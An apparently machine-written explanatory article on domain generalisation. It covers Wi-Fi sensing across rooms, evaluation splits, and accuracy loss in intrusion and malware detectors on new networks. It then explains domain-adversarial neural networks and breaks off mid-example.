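# Generalising to unseen environments: why adversarial domain adaptation helps some neural network architectures and not others

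## What is an unseen environment, and how is a model tested on one?

Domain generalisation is the study of machine learning models that must work in settings from which their developers had no data. A hospital may install a tumour detector trained on images from other hospitals, and a security firm may run person-recognition software on cameras that its developers never saw. Models often lose accuracy in these new settings. Two families of remedies stand out among the many available. One trains a neural network so that its internal representation of the data contains as little information as possible about where the data came from. The other adds altered or synthetic samples to the training set.

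Wi-Fi sensing is a useful example because the cause of the problem is easy to picture. A Wi-Fi receiver constantly measures how the signal has been distorted on its way from the transmitter. This measurement, called channel state information (CSI), records the attenuation and phase shift at each frequency for each pair of antennas. Radio waves arrive both directly and by reflecting off walls, furniture and people, so a person who sits down or walks past disturbs some of the paths, and a network can learn to recognise the activity from the disturbance. But everything else in the room affects the measurement too. *XAI2CSI* (Guarino, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) describes the reflections as a "fingerprint" of each setting, which even minor physical changes alter. *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds that antenna placement, the chip vendor's signal processing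 and interference also vary.

Suppose engineers record people walking, sitting and jumping in three rooms, label the recordings, and want the system to work in a fourth. The public dataset MM-Fi has this layout, with 40 volunteers, 27 actions and four rooms, though the studies discussed below use it to estimate body poses rather than to name activities.

### Environments and how they differ

An environment, or domain, is a setting in which data arise. Formally, it is a joint distribution $P(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$; here $x$ is a short stretch of CSI and $y$ is an activity. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, exclude two kinds of change from this definition. Converting units or rescaling numbers does not create a new environment, because the process that generated the data stays the same. Changing the set of activities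 creates a new task instead.

The definition allows one place to count as more than one environment. *Towards a Robust WiFi-based Fall Detection with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2020) uses recordings from five places, including a kitchen, a corridor and a lab, but counts ten environments because the recordings fall into two subsets that differ in date, number of actors, and position of furniture and equipment.

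The three rooms that supply labelled training data are source environments. The room where the system has to work is the target environment. Experimenters can't measure accuracy in a room without data from it, so they test the model on a held-out environment that stands in for the target. They keep data from the held-out environment out of training and out of every decision about the model.

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and the standard names for differences between environments depend on which factor changes. Here $S$ denotes a source room and $T$ denotes the new one.

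- Covariate shift: $P_S(x)\neq P_T(x)$ but $P_S(y\mid x)=P_T(y\mid x)$. People in the fourth room mostly stand far from the receiver, so faint disturbances become common, but any given signal still means the same activity.
- Label shift: $P_S(y)\neq P_T(y)$ but $P_S(x\mid y)=P_T(x\mid y)$. The fourth room is an office where people sit nearly all day, and sitting looks the same as before.
- Concept shift: $P_S(y\mid x)\neq P_T(y\mid x)$. A metal cabinet in the fourth room bends the reflections so that sitting down gives the pattern that picking something up gave in the first room. The signal is the same and the right answer has changed. Statisticians also call this posterior drift.

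Changes between real rooms rarely fit just one of these types of shift. Walking produces different CSI in a hall and in a small office, which rules out pure label shift. The change counts as covariate or concept shift depending on whether signals from different rooms overlap. If the signals from the four rooms never coincide, a single labelling rule could in principle fit them all and the shift is formally covariate, but the source data don't determine that rule for the fourth room's signals. If they do coincide and their labels conflict, no single rule fits, and more recordings from the first three rooms will not reveal the conflict. Napoli and Borin therefore consider it necessary to assume that the unseen environment shares some underlying structure with the source environments.

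### What the learner may see

The simplest approach ignores the rooms. Ordinary training pools all the source samples and minimises the average error:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n_1+n_2+n_3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(i)}_j),\,y^{(i)}_j\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $n_i$ is the number of samples from room $i$, and the loss $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions. The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. As *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) puts it, the learner treats the samples as if they all came from one domain. Benchmarks often make a small correction: Napoli and Borin fill each training batch with equal numbers from every source environment, so that a big dataset does not swamp a small one.

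More elaborate methods differ in what they require from the fourth room.

| Setting | Source rooms | Fourth room, before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | labelled recordings | nothing |
| Domain adaptation, in its usual unsupervised form | labelled recordings | recordings without labels |
| Adaptation from a few labelled samples | labelled recordings | a few labelled recordings of each activity |

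Wi-Fi sensing has examples of each. *From User Recognition to Activity Counting* (Bayik, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) describes AirFi, which trains on data from several environments and uses no target data, and FewSense, which fine-tunes on a handful of labelled target samples. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers JADA, which uses recordings from both source and target but needs activity labels only for the source.

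A result from one setting does not carry over to another. With recordings from the fourth room, an adaptation method can compare their signals with those from the first three rooms and make the two sets more alike. Without those recordings, it can only make the signals from the first three rooms more like each other, which may or may not help in an unseen room.

Scores still appear side by side even when the models had different access to target data. *WiFi Sensing via Reservoir Computing* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a small network on gestures under changes of room, person, receiver position, facing direction and standing position. Its average macro-F1, a metric that balances misses against false alarms and weights every gesture equally, was 82.0% with no target data and 88.5% after tuning on 200 labelled samples per gesture. Three larger networks averaged between 87.5% and 89.2%.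 The 82.0% is the fair comparison with these, because the larger networks had no target labels, whereas the 88.5% that appears to match them relied on up to 4,400 (200 for each of the dataset's 22 gestures).

### Leave-one-environment-out testing

The standard test for domain generalisation holds out each environment in turn. With four rooms it runs as follows.

1. Set room 4 aside completely. Its recordings may not enter pretraining, training or tuning, or even the calculation of the constants that rescale the inputs.
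2. Divide the recordings from rooms 1, 2 and 3 into a training part and a validation part.
3. Train the network under several choices of learning rate and other settings, and save copies, called checkpoints, along the way.
4. Keep the settings and the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy on the validation parts of rooms 1, 2 and 3.
5. Measure the accuracy of that one model on room 4.
6. Start again with room 1 held out, then room 2, then room 3. Repeat everything with several random seeds and average.

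Studies differ in how they split the source data into training and validation sets. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows DomainBed, a widely used test suite, and uses 20% of each source environment for validation. Napoli and Borin split the data by person instead, so that nobody appears in both sets.

Cheating is easiest at step 4, and it is often accidental. Someone who trains a model for 10,000 steps and reports the checkpoint that did best in room 4 has used room 4's labels, even if those labels weren't used in training. Napoli and Borin compared selection without target labels to an oracle that picks checkpoints by their target accuracy. For their most elaborate training pipelines, selection without target labels achieved 53% of the oracle's gain when the dataset changed and 26% when the phone's position on the body changed.

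It also matters that each room takes a turn as the test room. *RePos* (2026), a method for estimating poses from Wi-Fi, trains on the first three MM-Fi rooms and tests on the fourth, then adds the full rotation to check that the gain is not specific to one room. The rotation still gives only four scores, and these are not independent because any two training sets share two rooms, so a difference of a point or two between methods deserves little weight.

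### Why a random split flatters

The alternative is to divide all the recordings randomly between training and testing. MM-Fi offers both options. *Towards Robust and Realistic Human Pose Estimation via WiFi Signals* (2025) describes a random 3:1 split and a split by room, with three rooms for training and the fourth for testing. If the rooms contribute about equally, the two splits have nearly the same amount of training data. Only the split by room tests the model on an unseen environment.

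Near-duplication is one of two things that inflate the score on a random split. Guarino and colleagues cut their recordings into windows of 50 packets, each a third of a second long and overlapping the next by half. If such windows are shuffled before the split, most test windows will share half their packets with a window in the training set. The remedy is to split by blocks of time, as Guarino and colleagues did, or by whole groups of related recordings, as in *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025).

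The other is the room itself, which splitting the data by time does not address. Every test window still comes from a room whose background signal was in the labelled training data, so a rule that works only with that background can still score highly. Using a time-based split and five activities, Guarino and colleagues measured 88–98% for models trained on all settings, but at most 28% on an office held out entirely.

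The same thing happens with people. *Why Partitioning Matters* (2025) re-examines a published Wi-Fi method on a dataset of three volunteers, each of whom performed seven activities 20 times. The original study split the samples at random, so all three people could appear in both the training and test sets. The re-implementation closely matched the published scores under that split, but its accuracy was 60.7% when it was trained and tested on different people. The article estimates that the random split overstated F1 by about 32%. The random-split figure is a fair estimate of accuracy on further recordings of the same three people.

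### From a time series to a feature vector

A network for this task has a backbone, which turns the recording into a feature vector $z$ of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and a small label classifier, which predicts the activity from $z$. Methods that hide the environment generally act on $z$, so it helps to know how different backbones compute it. We write the recording as a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_T$, where $x_t$ holds all the CSI values at time $t$.

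A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis. At each position, a filter takes a weighted sum of a few consecutive steps, say five, across all CSI values. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so it responds to the same local pattern wherever that pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers, so they cover longer stretches of time. Finally, the network takes the average or maximum of each filter's response over time, and the resulting numbers, one per filter, form the vector $z$.

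Many Wi-Fi systems rearrange CSI into an image and apply two-dimensional convolutional filters to it. Bayik and colleagues did this to count how many people were doing each activity, and tested how much the order of the data mattered. Scrambling the time axis in the same way for every sample raised the average error per count from 0.08 to 0.20, while scrambling the axis of antennas and frequencies raised it only to 0.09. The filters clearly depended on which measurements were close together in time.

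A recurrent network reads the sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary, the state $h_t$. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU) the update is

$$h_t=(1-g_t)\odot h_{t-1}+g_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate state computed from $x_t$ and the previous state, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the gate $g_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary to overwrite. The network computes $g_t$ afresh at each step, so it can hold a piece of information for a long time and then drop it. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the older design, keeps a second memory vector and has separate gates for erasing, writing and output. The last state usually serves as $z$, though some systems pool over all the states.

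A transformer handles all the time steps at once. It turns each step, or each short block of steps, into a vector called a token and adds a code for its position, without which it would have no notion of order. In each layer every token becomes a weighted average over all the tokens,

$$\sum_s a_{ts}v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\big(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d\big)$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are three learned projections of the tokens and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. The softmax makes the weights for each token positive and gives them a sum of 1. The start of a movement can thus influence the representation of its end directly, without passing through every state in between. The average of the final tokens, or one extra token reserved for the purpose, gives $z$. Developers often pretrain transformers on large collections of other data. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, assembled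 1.3 million Wi-Fi samples from 14 datasets, masked parts of the signals and trained networks to fill in the gaps.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The word causes a good deal of confusion, because it names three techniques that all bear on new environments.

Adversarial domain adaptation adds a domain classifier, a small network that takes $z$ and predicts which room the recording came from. Training improves the classifier's predictions while pushing the backbone to produce features that make them worse, commonly by reversing the sign of the gradient passed back from the classifier. The recordings are not changed. The backbone, label classifier and domain classifier together form a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

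An adversarial example, by contrast, is an altered input. Someone takes a recording $x$ with label $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that raises the loss as much as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. For colour photographs, it is commonly 8/255 of the full range of each pixel value. Adding such samples to the training set is called adversarial augmentation, and it does not require a domain classifier or room labels. Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats robustness to these perturbations and generalisation to new domains as separate problems.

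A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces synthetic data by training two networks against each other. The generator produces synthetic samples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, until the synthetic samples pass as real. The discriminator predicts whether a sample is real or synthetic, whereas a domain classifier predicts which room it came from. The two approaches are sometimes grouped together. The survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues classifies CrossGR, a gesture recogniser that generates synthetic data with a GAN, as domain alignment, along with methods that make features from different rooms indistinguishable. To interpret a paper's claim that "adversarial training" helped in a new room, a reader needs to know whether the opposing network received a feature vector or a signal, and what it had to predict.

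## How much accuracy is lost in a new environment, and why?

Computer security offers unusually direct measurements of accuracy loss, because a detector trained on one network or test machine usually has to work on another. In the two main cases below, one on network traffic and one on malware, detectors that looked nearly perfect in the source environment did badly outside it, for more than one reason.

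### Intrusion detectors on two other networks

An intrusion detector labels each record of network traffic as attack or benign. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small detectors on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from a testbed of connected industrial devices under 14 kinds of attack. They then ran the detectors, without retraining, on two other networks: Gotham, with 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT, an industrial control testbed.

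The three datasets store different information, so the detectors could use only 16 yes/no inputs. Four are TCP flags, which computers use to open, acknowledge and close a connection, and four give the protocol. The other eight describe the source and destination ports, the numbers that direct a message to a program. Detectors are known to memorise port numbers, so Hakim and colleagues replaced each number with one of four categories: no port, well-known, registered or dynamic.

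The detectors were a decision tree, a small fully connected network, a one-dimensional convolutional network and an LSTM. The convolutional network and the LSTM treated the 16 inputs as a sequence, although their order is arbitrary.

The table gives the results with attacks at their natural frequency, which is 10.6% of records in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL-IIoT. Recall (R) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and precision (P) is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign records flagged, calculated from the published accuracy, recall and attack frequency.

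| Detector | Edge-IIoTset F1 | Gotham recall | Gotham false alarms | Gotham F1 | WUSTL recall | WUSTL false alarms | WUSTL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 57% | 56% | 0.180 | 98% | 99% | 0.134 |
| Fully connected | 0.972 | 58% | 36% | 0.253 | 74% | 99% | 0.104 |
| Convolutional | 0.971 | 46% | 39% | 0.192 | 73% | 98% | 0.102 |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 61% | 34% | 0.275 | 67% | 99% | 0.093 |

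Every detector lost more than 70% of its F1 score. On WUSTL-IIoT, all four flagged nearly all benign traffic, and did so more often than they flagged attacks. On Gotham, the decision tree did no better than chance, while the LSTM and the fully connected network could still partly distinguish attacks from benign traffic.

The LSTM's lead on Gotham disappeared when Hakim and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and tested on another Gotham sample. The LSTM averaged 0.254 and the convolutional network 0.277. The convolutional network's score had a standard deviation of 0.106, so a single run is weak evidence of which network is better. Given these results and the LSTM's last place on WUSTL-IIoT, its lead on Gotham is not evidence that recurrent networks generalise better.

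The source score of 0.97 also calls for careful interpretation. Four flags, four protocols and two sets of four port categories allow at most 1,024 distinct inputs, but the Edge-IIoTset sample has 299,461 records. A random split therefore repeatedly puts the same inputs in both the training and test sets, so a lookup table could score well.

Detectors can lose accuracy even between closely related networks. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset with largely the same attack tools but a different network layout. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.997 on a random split of the 2017 data. It scored 0.776 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018, and 0.459 in the opposite direction. Some of this drop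 reflects an inflated random-split score or bad data rather than the change of network. Holding out whole attack campaigns within the 2017 data brought the best F1 down to 0.596, and a version of the dataset with corrected labels and traffic records raised it to 0.949.

### Malware detectors on real machines

A behavioural malware detector classifies a program by what it does when it runs. Developers usually collect training data in a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs suspicious programs and records their actions. The record, called a trace, lists events such as creating a file or starting a process. Once installed, the detector has to classify traces from customers' own machines.

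In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the first measurement of how malware detectors trained on sandbox data perform on real machines. Their sandbox data covered about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs run in two commercial sandboxes. Their real-machine data included about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs, collected in the first half of 2018 from an antivirus company's customers in more than 100 countries. They trained the detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

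The experiments covered three designs from earlier research. The first counts pairs of neighbouring items in the trace and feeds the counts to a residual network, the second combines convolution with attention, and the third is a transformer. The measure is the share of malware caught when the alarm threshold flags 1% of benign programs. Random guessing would catch 1% of the malware at that threshold.

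| Design | Trained and tested on sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1 to real machines, settings chosen on sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1 to real machines, settings chosen on real machines | Trained and tested on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair counts | 95.0% | 11.2% | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| Convolution and attention | 94.2% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 43.5% |
| Transformer | 93.2% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 42.8% |

The usually quoted fall from 95% to 17% understates the loss for sandbox-trained detectors. Kaya and colleagues had too little real-machine malware for a separate validation set, so they chose the best settings by test score, as the oracle in the previous section did. A developer with only sandbox data would have ended up nearer 11%. The threshold also makes the loss look smaller, because setting it at 1% false alarms on real machines requires labelled traces from real machines.

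However, the metric allows very few false alarms, which makes the detectors look less useful than they are. Given one malicious and one benign program from real machines, the pair-count detector gave the malicious one the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 99% on sandbox traces. It could still rank programs fairly well, but not well enough to catch many malicious ones with so few false alarms.

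A detector trained on data from real machines can also do worse in a sandbox. Kaya, Chen and colleagues report on their project's website that one such detector caught 49.5% of malware on real machines but only 9.0% in the first sandbox.

### Features that stop predicting the label

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the source environments for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. One example is time-to-live (TTL), a counter in every internet packet that starts at a value that depends on the sender's operating system, commonly 64 or 128, and drops by one at each hop. Atif and Ali explain in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) that different machines generated the attacks and the benign traffic in the UNSW-NB15 dataset. A detector can therefore score well by using TTL to recognise the machine.

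Suppose a source network provides 500 attack records and 500 benign records. A burst of failed connections appears in 400 attack records and 100 benign ones. A high TTL appears in 475 attack records and 25 benign ones, because most attacks came from one machine. In the new network, bursts are as informative as before, but attackers and ordinary users have the same mix of machines, so a high TTL appears in 50 records of each class.

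| Rule | Accuracy in the source network | Accuracy in the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Flag bursts of failed connections | 80% | 80% |
| Flag high TTL | 95% | 50% |

If the two features are independent within each class, using both is no more accurate on the source data than using TTL alone. TTL is the stronger evidence there, so the most accurate detector follows it whenever the two disagree, and nothing in ordinary training favours bursts.

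Suppose we add a second source network of the same size, whose TTL values are as uninformative as those in the new network. On the pooled data, the TTL rule's accuracy drops to 72.5%, while the burst rule's stays at 80%. The most accurate rule now flags any record that has either feature, and it is 77% accurate in the new network. Using two different source networks exposes most of the problem, even if no one has identified the shortcut.

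Kaya and colleagues identified more than 100 artefacts of this kind in the real datasets. For example, activity involving Spotify occurred in 3% of the second sandbox's traces, all from malware, and in 0.2% of traces from real machines, none from malware. The sandbox operator had probably installed Spotify to make the machine look realistic, and viruses that infect other programs had infected it.

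The sandbox-trained detector also used trace length, a subtler shortcut. Some malware recognises a sandbox and stops early, so very short sandbox traces are often malicious. Very short traces from real machines are no more likely to be malicious than others, but the detector still gave them high scores.

Shortcuts are hard to remove by hand. Atif and Ali trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with equal numbers of attack and benign records. With TTL removed, its F1 in the new network was still only 0.05. Removing packet lengths as well lowered it to 0.03, and removing three further TCP features raised it to 0.81. F1 on the original network stayed at about 0.997 throughout, so a developer could not have used it to choose which features to remove. Atif and Ali chose the last feature set by its score in the new network, so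 a developer without labels from that network could not expect an F1 of 0.81.

Hakim and colleagues tried to block a shortcut by replacing port numbers with categories. They then applied SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs, to the decision tree and the fully connected network. Port categories were the five most important inputs for both models and accounted for 83% and 73% of total importance, respectively. The tree relied most on the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack records in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT.

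This dependence seems unlikely to fully explain the collapse on WUSTL-IIoT, although Hakim and colleagues consider it sufficient. If the tree had only lost its best sign of an attack, it should have missed most attacks. It caught 98% of them and flagged 99% of benign traffic, so something else in the records must have triggered the alerts. The port comparison also omits how often benign traffic lacks a destination port, which matters just as much for whether the feature separates the classes.

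### Changed proportions

Precision depends on how common attacks are, even if the detector treats each kind of record exactly as before. If attacks are a fraction $\pi$ of the traffic, and the detector has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In a sample of 1,000 WUSTL-IIoT records with attacks at their natural frequency, 73 are attacks and 927 are benign. The decision tree detects 71 of the attacks but raises about 921 false alarms, which gives a precision of 7% and an F1 of 0.134. Flagging every record would give an F1 of 0.136.

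Hakim and colleagues also tested on samples that they describe as class-balanced, and the ranking of the two networks reversed. The tree scored 0.530 on WUSTL-IIoT and 0.171 on Gotham, and the other detectors also did better on WUSTL-IIoT. They conclude that the choice of evaluation protocol can change which network looks harder. The reversal is mostly due to the different share of attacks in each sample, which the published accuracy, precision and recall imply was about 37% for WUSTL-IIoT but only 10% for Gotham. The tree's recall and false-alarm rate on WUSTL-IIoT barely changed from the earlier test. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.54 on the class-balanced WUSTL-IIoT sample and about 0.19 on the Gotham one.

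In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Layeghy and Portmann (2022) trained detectors on each of four network datasets and tested them on the other three. The F1 of the four supervised detectors fell by an average of 56 percentage points. The results also depended heavily on which dataset was used for training and which for testing. One tree-based detector scored 94.8% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.9% the other way round. Layeghy and Portmann attribute this to simple rules on features such as TTL, and their analysis supports that in part. But class balance could also explain some of the difference, because attacks make up 99.6% of BoT-IoT and only 4% of UNSW-NB15. A detector that flagged everything as an attack would have an F1 of 99.8% on BoT-IoT and less than 8% on UNSW-NB15.

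Class proportions can't account for all the asymmetry, because Atif and Ali equalised them and still found it. Their XGBoost detector scored 0.81 in one direction and 0.07 in the other. They suspect that a detector trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where most attacks are floods of traffic, learns to look for volume and so fails on the quieter attacks in UNSW-NB15. They did not test this by checking recall for each type of attack.

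F1 can mislead on its own even when attack and benign traffic are equally common. Atif and Ali also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language transformer, on traffic records written out as text. In the new network, it caught 87% of attacks but flagged 78% of benign traffic. Its F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging everything. This was a single training run on features chosen for XGBoost, so it is weak evidence about transformers in general.

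The mix within a class can change too, and this caused much of the loss in the malware case. Kaya and colleagues' metric fixes the false-alarm rate, so it depends on the types of malware but not on malware's overall share. Antivirus products use quick checks to remove familiar threats before any behavioural detector runs, so the detector is left with the harder ones. Malware that belonged to no known family made up 24% of the real-machine test malware but only 5% of the sandbox test malware. When Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox malware to match the mix of families on real machines, detection fell from 93% to 63%. The traces still came from the sandbox, so differences in how programs behave on different machines did not cause this 30-point drop.

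### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained network outputs a prediction for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. The training data do little to determine the prediction for such an input, so models that agree in the source environment may disagree in a new one. On Edge-IIoTset, the decision tree and the fully connected network disagreed on 5 of 59,893 test records. On Gotham, one flagged 56% of benign traffic and the other 36%.

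Edge-IIoTset contained almost no traffic that used UDP, one of the internet's two main transport protocols, so the detectors had almost no examples of normal UDP traffic to learn from. A worse problem was that WUSTL-IIoT does not record TCP flags, and Hakim and colleagues filled the four missing inputs with zeros. Practically every packet in a normal TCP connection carries at least one of these flags, so a TCP record with none of them may well look abnormal to a detector trained on Edge-IIoTset. This could explain why almost everything in WUSTL-IIoT set off an alarm. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate this effect. Retraining all four detectors without the flags would isolate it.

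Kaya and colleagues measured unfamiliarity more directly, with a drift detector, which scores how unusual an input is for a trained network and rejects the most unusual ones. When set to reject 10% of traces from the sandbox used in training, it rejected 53% of malware traces and 39% of benign traces from real machines. Unfamiliar inputs did not account for all of the lost accuracy, because even after a stricter setting rejected 68% of the real-machine malware, the malware detector caught only 26% of the rest.

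The launcher for the game platform Roblox shows how this happens with a harmless program. On real machines, people click through its menus, and it either downloads game files or starts a game. In one sandbox, it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. In the other, it downloaded files but never started a game. The drift detector consistently rejected the launcher's real-machine traces because no one was using the launcher in the sandbox.

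These causes overlap, and neither case shows exactly how much of the loss comes from each. All three could just as easily occur together in the Wi-Fi rooms from the previous section. The model could use a background signal as a shortcut, and the new room could have different proportions of activities and reflections that no source room produced.

### How much of the loss can be recovered

A few labelled samples from the new environment helped some of the intrusion detectors but not others. Hakim and colleagues split the Gotham sample in half, used up to a quarter of one half for further training, and tested the detectors on the other half.

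| Detector | Gotham F1 before | Effect of labelled Gotham data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | No gain until 14,805 samples, then 0.638 |
| LSTM | about 0.28 | 0.585 with 2,961 samples, falling to 0.429 with 14,805 |
| Fully connected | 0.264 | 0.289 with 14,805 samples |
| Convolutional | about 0.19 | No gain at any size |

The tree had an advantage because Hakim and colleagues rebuilt it from all the original data plus the new samples, but fine-tuned the neural networks on the new samples alone. Comparing the LSTM with the convolutional network is fairer because both were fine-tuned the same way, and the difference between them is large. However, both are tiny models that read unordered inputs as a sequence, and the comparison covers only one target network. The LSTM's later decline may come from the way the training weights changed with each sample's class proportions, but Hakim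 and colleagues did not test this. None of these results involve alignment, and a neural network that improves with labelled target data may not improve when trained against a domain classifier.

Kaya and colleagues tried something closer to alignment that needed no real-machine traces for the training itself. About 15,000 programs had run in both sandboxes. For each one, they added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for giving its two traces similar feature vectors:

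$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}}-\alpha\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\!\big(z_i^{(1)},z_i^{(2)}\big)$$

Here $z_i^{(1)}$ and $z_i^{(2)}$ are the feature vectors of program $i$ in the two sandboxes, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the network must match them. Features such as Spotify, which appear in only one sandbox, make the vectors differ, so training pushes the network to ignore them. The aim is the same as in domain-adversarial training, but there is no domain classifier.

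The invariance term removed some of the information about the sandbox from the features. A separate classifier could at first identify which sandbox a trace came from with 94% accuracy, but this fell to 74% as $\alpha$ increased. The gain on real machines was small. Adjusting the mix of malware families in the training set to match real-machine data had already raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. With the invariance term, detection was 19.1% at $\alpha=0.02$, 20.5% at 0.08, 21.6% at 0.32 and 20.6% at 1.28.

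Kaya and colleagues suggest that the strongest setting was excessive because some features that differ between sandboxes are useful. Suppose a malware family detects the first sandbox and stops, but runs fully in the second. The first trace contains almost nothing, while the second contains the malicious behaviour. Forcing the feature vectors of the two traces to be similar can remove information about that behaviour, which the detector needs. At the extreme, the network could satisfy the extra term by giving every program the same vector.

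The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. The real-machine test set had only about 400 malicious programs, so the drop from 21.6% to 20.6% is a difference of about four programs. When Kaya and colleagues trained on real machines and matched traces from different customers, the strongest setting of the term performed best, at 51.8% against 50.6% without it. The loss of accuracy in the source environment is clearer. According to the project's website, the detector with both adjustments caught 69.0% of malware in the first sandbox, compared with 93.2% for an ordinary detector.

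Other researchers can submit detectors through the website for testing on the real-machine traces. Its leaderboard lists only entries from Kaya and colleagues, all dated March 2025. The best result for training on sandbox data is 21.6%.

*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes one member of the earlier group, avoids learning directly from correlations in the traces by having a large language model read sandbox reports and write detection rules. The team discarded every rule that flagged a benign training program. Over the following year, the remaining rules held up better than neural networks and decision trees trained on the same kind of reports. Saul and colleagues suggest that a language model can recognise Spotify as a music service and so would not treat it as a sign of malware. All their tests used sandbox reports, so the rules have been tested on newer malware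 but not yet on real machines.

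## How does adversarial domain adaptation work?

Kaya and colleagues could match feature vectors one to one because the same programs had run in both sandboxes. Few datasets contain such pairs; a person cannot, for example, repeat exactly the same walk in two rooms. Adversarial domain adaptation compares whole collections of samples rather than matched pairs, so it only requires each sample to be labelled with its environment.

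Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the usual way of training such a network. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, described it more fully under the name DANN. Both papers assume labelled data from one source environment and unlabelled data from one target environment.

### The parts and the loss

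A DANN has three sets of weights: $\theta_f$ in the backbone, $\theta_y$ in the label classifier and $\theta_d$ in the domain classifier. Both classifiers take the same feature vector $z$ as input. A gradient reversal layer, which has no weights, sits between the backbone and the domain classifier.

With $n$ source samples and $n'$ target samples, the combined loss is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}L_y^i(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}L_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i\in T}L_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)\right).$$

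$L_y^i$ is the label classifier's loss on sample $i$, $L_d^i$ is the domain classifier's loss, and the reversal weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Only source samples enter the first sum, because the target samples have no labels. Training adjusts $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ to minimise $E$, and $\theta_d$ to maximise it. The domain loss has a minus sign, so maximising $E$ over $\theta_d$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, while minimising $E$ over $\theta_f$ pushes its accuracy down.

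Standard software minimises one loss over all the weights, and the reversal layer makes that sufficient. It follows one rule when data pass forward through the network and another when gradients pass back:

$$R(z)=z,\qquad \frac{dR}{dz}=-\lambda I.$$

The domain classifier therefore receives the features unchanged, but the backbone receives the domain gradient multiplied by $-\lambda$. Minimising $L_y+L_d$, with $L_d$ computed through $R$, then moves every set of weights in the right direction. The 2014 paper has the correct sign on the domain term in this loss, but the 2015 paper has an extra minus sign there. If implemented as written, the extra sign cancels the reversal and trains the backbone to make the environments easier to tell apart.

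### One training step

1. Draw a batch, half from the labelled source data and half from the unlabelled target data. Ganin and Lempitsky used 128 samples.
2. Run the whole batch through the backbone to get the feature vectors.
3. Apply the label classifier to the source half and compute $L_y$.
4. Pass all the feature vectors through the reversal layer to the domain classifier and compute $L_d$.
5. Send the gradient of $L_y$ back through the label classifier and the backbone.
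6. Send the gradient of $L_d$ back through the domain classifier, multiply it by $-\lambda$ at the reversal layer, and add the result to the backbone's gradient.
7. Move every weight a small step against the gradient it received.

After training, the developer discards the domain classifier and keeps the backbone and label classifier.

Consider a single backbone weight, currently 1.00, with a learning rate of 0.1. Its task gradient (from $L_y$) is 0.30, and its domain gradient (from $L_d$) is 0.20. With $\lambda=0.5$ it receives

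$$0.30-0.5\times0.20=0.20,$$

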